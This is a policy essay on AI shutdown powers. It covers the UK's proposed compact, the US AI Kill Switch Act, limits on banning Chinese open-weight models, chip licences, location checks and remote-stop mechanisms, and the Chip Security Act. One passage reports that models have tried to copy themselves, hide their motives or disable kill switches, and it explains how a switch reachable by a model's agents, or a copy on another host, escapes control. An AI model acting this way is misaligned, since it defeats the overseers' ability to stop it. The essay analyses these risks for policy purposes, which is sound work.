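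On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

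A practical argument for seeking agreement first is that most leading models belong to American companies, so a British shutdown order would depend on a foreign company's cooperation. Without that cooperation, Britain could only block access within its own borders, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok.

Even if the G20 agreed on the compact, its principles would not stop a system in an emergency. Someone would still need the legal power to order a shutdown, and Britain could prepare that power while it negotiates. A domestic law could at least cover models that run in British data centres, and would give the government a concrete proposal to show other countries.

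### Who should hold the power?

Officials could use a kill switch by mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control vaguely, which supports Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about unclear limits. A Secretary who misread an ambiguous log could shut down a model that millions of people use. The required consultation, the audit and the report to Congress provide some protection, but the audit checks only whether the company obeyed. No one outside the executive branch has to examine the evidence before the order takes effect.

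The same vague definition could let an administration punish a company it dislikes. This is a realistic concern because a federal judge found, in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Appeals under the Act would go to the D.C. Circuit, which was more deferential to the Pentagon than the judge was. The Secretary could also order a company to suspend users after an incident, including anyone the Secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Such an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but an official could still use one to silence critics who rely on the system.

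The sponsors' best answer is that the government already switches models off without proper rules. Lieu wants it to have "clear authority and process", and the Act would give a company a written test, a deadline for an answer and a court to appeal to, none of which was clear in June. But the bill doesn't amend export law, so an administration that found the Act's conditions inconvenient could send another letter from the Commerce Department.

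Kennedy proposes leaving the switch with companies, which avoids political abuse, but companies lose business when they use the switch. DW points out that even the AI Kill Switch Act would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

It seems best to let both the company and the government stop a system, but to make the government's orders temporary. An order could take effect at once and lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. The government could then respond to a real emergency within hours, and a mistaken or malicious order would do limited damage. Judges would also see the evidence in time to act on it, which never happened in the June case.

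Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems. This support doesn't settle who should control a shutdown, because people who want companies to be able to shut down their systems may still not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to do it.

A shutdown would also harm people who depend on the system. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exclude nearly all medical software companies, so Paul was wrong to suggest that this kind of law must require every doctor to build a switch. But a prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop working when the model did. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the Secretary's order would only have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that doesn't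 include damage from the shutdown itself.

Congress could require the Secretary to choose the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident, in line with Feldgoise and colleagues' advice. It could also require hospitals, utilities and other critical services to keep a backup for any model they cannot safely lose.

Supporters argue that kill switches would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares them to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers who can shut down their agents to win more customers. TechTarget reports that some companies already put similar provisions in their contracts with AI suppliers, which is some evidence of demand. But a hospital that wants to be able to stop its own AI tool may not want a federal official to have that power too.

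Some models might resist being switched off. Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. The sponsors want reliable controls because of this danger, and the bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident in itself. This is reasonable, because a switch that cuts off a model's computing power can work without the model's cooperation. It offers much less protection if it runs on the same machines as the model and uses passwords the model's agents can reach.

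The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary give orders only to "the covered entity at issue", but stopping a model that has copied itself elsewhere may require help from cloud companies or network operators. If a copy were running on a small hosting company's servers, the Secretary could order the developer to act but could not use the Act to order the hosting company to disconnect it.

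## Open-weight models and switches built into chips

An order to a model's developer does little once the weights are on other people's machines, as with DeepSeek and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Rep. Ted Lieu has said, according to his office, that the AI Kill Switch Act as currently written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change them however they want after release.

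### What a government can still stop

Governments can act against the sites that supply an open-weight model, the machines that run it and any users they can identify. The table shows how these measures apply to DeepSeek and Kimi.

| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the app from stores and block the website | The developer's own chatbot in that country | Downloaded weights, and the chatbot elsewhere |
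| Remove the weights from hosting sites | New downloads from those sites | Existing copies, including any that people upload elsewhere |
| Bar official use | Use by agencies, and by contractors if the rule covers them | All other private use |
| Forbid cloud companies to host the model | Use on rented chips in that country | Copies on private machines and foreign clouds |
| Act against identified users | Those users' copies | Everyone else's copies |

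Italy's order against DeepSeek covered only the company's own service. A rule against cloud hosting would have a larger immediate effect on businesses, because many rent the chips that run their open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb would have to replace both if its hosting companies could no longer run them. The rule could not affect a Chinese military project, also described by IANS, that called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

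A regulator may also fail to recognise the model it has banned. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, but the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

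Action against individual users usually comes after the harm. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the two committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model.

The committees also describe a case that weakens the argument for emergency shutdowns of hosted models. According to an American developer unnamed in the committees' foreword, by September the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. Commerce could restrict Fable 5 with a letter, but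 it has no comparable way to withdraw Zhipu's weights.

### The American debate over Chinese models

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off an argument in Silicon Valley and Washington about banning Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration had already considered several restrictions the year before. According to an Axios report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), officials discussed security warnings about Chinese laboratories and an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for security incidents. The Commerce Department also circulated a draft rule based on its powers over supply chains. None of these proposals took effect, because some officials feared that too much regulation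 would hold back innovation. By July 2026, some of those officials had left and Chinese models had improved.

Commerce also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, although supporters expected a listing to restrict American use of the laboratories' technology. Zhipu is already on the list, and its weights are still public. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, Commerce had not listed any company over the accusations that Chinese developers had trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

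On 20 November the two House committees published their report, with 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for buyers. The administration was considering the milder step of requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. American officials had still not restricted or punished the Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

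The committees worry most about dependence on the models, which they compare to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' evidence only partly supports the comparison. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model that was embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

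Downloaded weights also protect a customer from a foreign shutdown. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen, would lose access to new versions but could keep running the ones it has. Foreign customers of Fable 5 did not have this protection in June.

The committees make a stronger case when they warn that training could give a model hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Keeping such a model out of a power station's control systems makes sense even if it remains available everywhere else. The government would first have to find out which models it uses itself. Reuters reported in September that a government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

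A general ban would do much less against cyberattacks, because criminals and foreign armies could ignore it. Slashdot reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that the administration could consider procurement bans but that it was "ultimately impossible to ban" the models. Small companies would also pay more, because America still lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. David Sacks, now an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of trying to use the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. The security concerns may still be valid, but officials should be wary of evidence from companies that would gain customers from a ban.

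### How a chip could be made to stop

Every copy of a model needs chips to run, so a government that cannot reach the weights might try to control the hardware instead. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading supplier. There are three main ways to make a chip stop on someone else's instructions.

To make a chip depend on a renewable licence, its maker stores a verification key in the chip and keeps the matching signing key secret. The maker then issues signed licences, each allowing one numbered chip to run until a certain date or for a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature and slows down or stops when its licence runs out. The owner can deliver a new licence on a memory stick, so this method can work on a network without an internet connection.

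A shorter licence would stop a smuggled or stolen chip sooner, but it would also be more likely to interrupt legitimate users. A smuggled chip with a 90-day licence could work for up to 90 days after the maker decided not to renew it. The keep-alive message that Mark Nitzberg suggested is in effect a one-minute licence. It would stop a stolen chip almost at once, but it would also stop a hospital's chip whenever its connection failed for longer than a minute.

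A **location check** estimates how far a chip is from a server in a known place by timing the chip's reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. That rules out a data centre in China, because even Hainan, its southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

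A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested network. A smuggler might also extract the chip's key and put it in a device in Singapore, which would answer while the chip works in Shenzhen. The check only produces information, so it can't stop a smuggled chip from working unless the chip also has a geofence, which locks the chip when it is outside permitted places.

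With a **remote command**, the maker or a government sends a signed instruction and the chip switches itself off. This is the fastest method if the chip is online, but it is also the easiest to defeat, because the owner can block the message or disconnect the machine. The chip then keeps running, whereas a licence stops the chip when no message arrives.

| | What the maker must provide | How it might fail | How someone might abuse it |
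|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A tamper-resistant counter or clock, and years of renewals | An owner bypasses the check, or the maker goes out of business | Refusing renewals to a rival or a foreign government |
| Location check | A secret key in each chip, and servers near many data centres | Someone copies the key, or a slow network causes false alarms | Mapping customers' data centres for spies or an attacker |
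| Remote command | Software that accepts stop messages, and a secure channel | The owner disconnects the chip | Stopping many chips at once with a stolen signing key |

All three depend on secrets and software that owners, who have the hardware, can spend months or years attacking. All three also stop everything else running on the chip. Chips already in use would not have the new features unless the maker could add them through an update and the owner agreed to install it.

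### Nvidia's dispute with Beijing

On 31 July 2025 China's cyber regulator announced that it had met Nvidia about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

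China's suspicion stemmed from the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill introduced in May 2025 that would make exporters fit advanced chips with a way to check their location. But the bill is not evidence that the H20 already had this feature, still less that anyone could switch the chip off.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded with a post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company published it in English and Chinese, assuring Beijing that no switch existed and urging Washington not to require one. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It notes that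 the company's processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that let the government obtain the keys to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the project failed. The comparison is apt in that Clipper also relied on a secret that the government promised to protect. But someone who stole the signing key for a kill switch could stop machines rather than read messages, which would be noticed sooner and could do more immediate damage.

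Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since Chinese customers will not want chips that Washington can disable. The objection is still serious for any switch that a single key controls, but it is weaker against location checks, which the post hardly discusses. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding feature, but rejects hardware controls that work without the user's consent. A smuggler would not consent to a location check, so optional software cannot catch the people the Chip Security Act is meant to catch.

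### The Chip Security Act

Smugglers typically claim that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then send them on to China. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that exporters could catch this by comparing the declared destination with the chip's real location. GeoComply sells location checks, so it would benefit from a rule requiring them, but its account of the problem is plausible.

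The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Under the committee's text, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Commerce could choose among methods including on-site audits, company statements and location pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training but seems to be right, and Commerce could fix the problem by writing rules that require audits at short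 notice.

The Chip Security Act is a bill about tracking chips, not disabling them. It can't be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. This clause stops the Commerce Department from using the law to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit Nvidia from building one or Congress from requiring one later. The Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

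Tracking would still make a later switch easier to build. A chip that can prove its identity and answer signed messages from a trusted server has much of what it needs to obey a stop command. Chinese buyers therefore have some reason to worry about the bill, even though it requires no switch. They would worry less if human inspectors audited the chips instead of a server pinging them.

The industry's objection that tracking may not be possible has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America,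 2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is at most evidence that Nvidia could build the feature, and smugglers might still be able to defeat it.

By July, supporters expected the Senate to attach the bill to the annual defence act along with two other chip bills (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the three bills the last approval they needed. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

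The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, and the House could vote on it the same week. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says the chip measures gained momentum after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the company Megaspeed, whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the United States will probably soon require tracking for exported AI chips, but not a built-in switch.

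### Halting AI through its computing power

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a coordinated international halt would need. The institute is a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The paper's measures include tracking chips, gathering them in monitored data centres, watching the factories that make them, and preventing the weights of powerful models from spreading. Governments would build these capabilities in advance so that they could call a halt if they decided they needed one.

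Such a plan may not require a switch in every chip. If the chips are in a few registered data centres with inspectors present, officials can have the machines turned off. Chip-level switches matter more where inspectors cannot go, but a government that refuses inspectors would probably also refuse to buy chips with a built-in foreign switch.

Controlling computing power works better against future models than against those already in circulation. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model can run on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Inspectors looking for clusters of thousands of chips might prevent another training run like V3's, but they would miss that server. A halt after a dangerous open-weight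 release would therefore leave the model in use, which is why the institute's researchers treat the spread of weights as part of the same problem.

Nvidia's security objection is stronger against a worldwide switch, because attackers would gain far more from stealing its key. Governments could reduce the risk by limiting the switch to chips for large AI data centres, keeping it out of CT scanners and cars. They could also require several governments, say three of five, to sign a stop command, each with its own key. A thief would then have to steal three keys, but in a real emergency the system could keep running while governments argued.

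Trade is a harder obstacle, because American control of Nvidia gives Washington influence over foreign data centres only while foreigners keep buying Nvidia's chips. If the United States held the switch, China and others would have a reason to buy elsewhere or speed up their own chip production, and each chip made without the switch would make a later halt less effective. An international agreement could avoid this by letting buyers share control of the switch, but Beijing's reaction to tracking alone suggests the negotiations would be difficult.

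The third objection is that whoever controlled the switch could stop a rival company, a critical newspaper's servers or another country's ministries. Concentrating chips in a few authorised data centres would also give their operators and governments privileged access to whatever AI was still allowed. No official or company can take open-weight models away from everyone, and a halt would remove some of that independence. The case for a halt depends on how likely one thinks it is that an AI system will cause a catastrophe that narrower measures could not stop. Tracking exported chips can be justified on much weaker assumptions, because it helps enforce existing export law even if nobody ever orders a halt.
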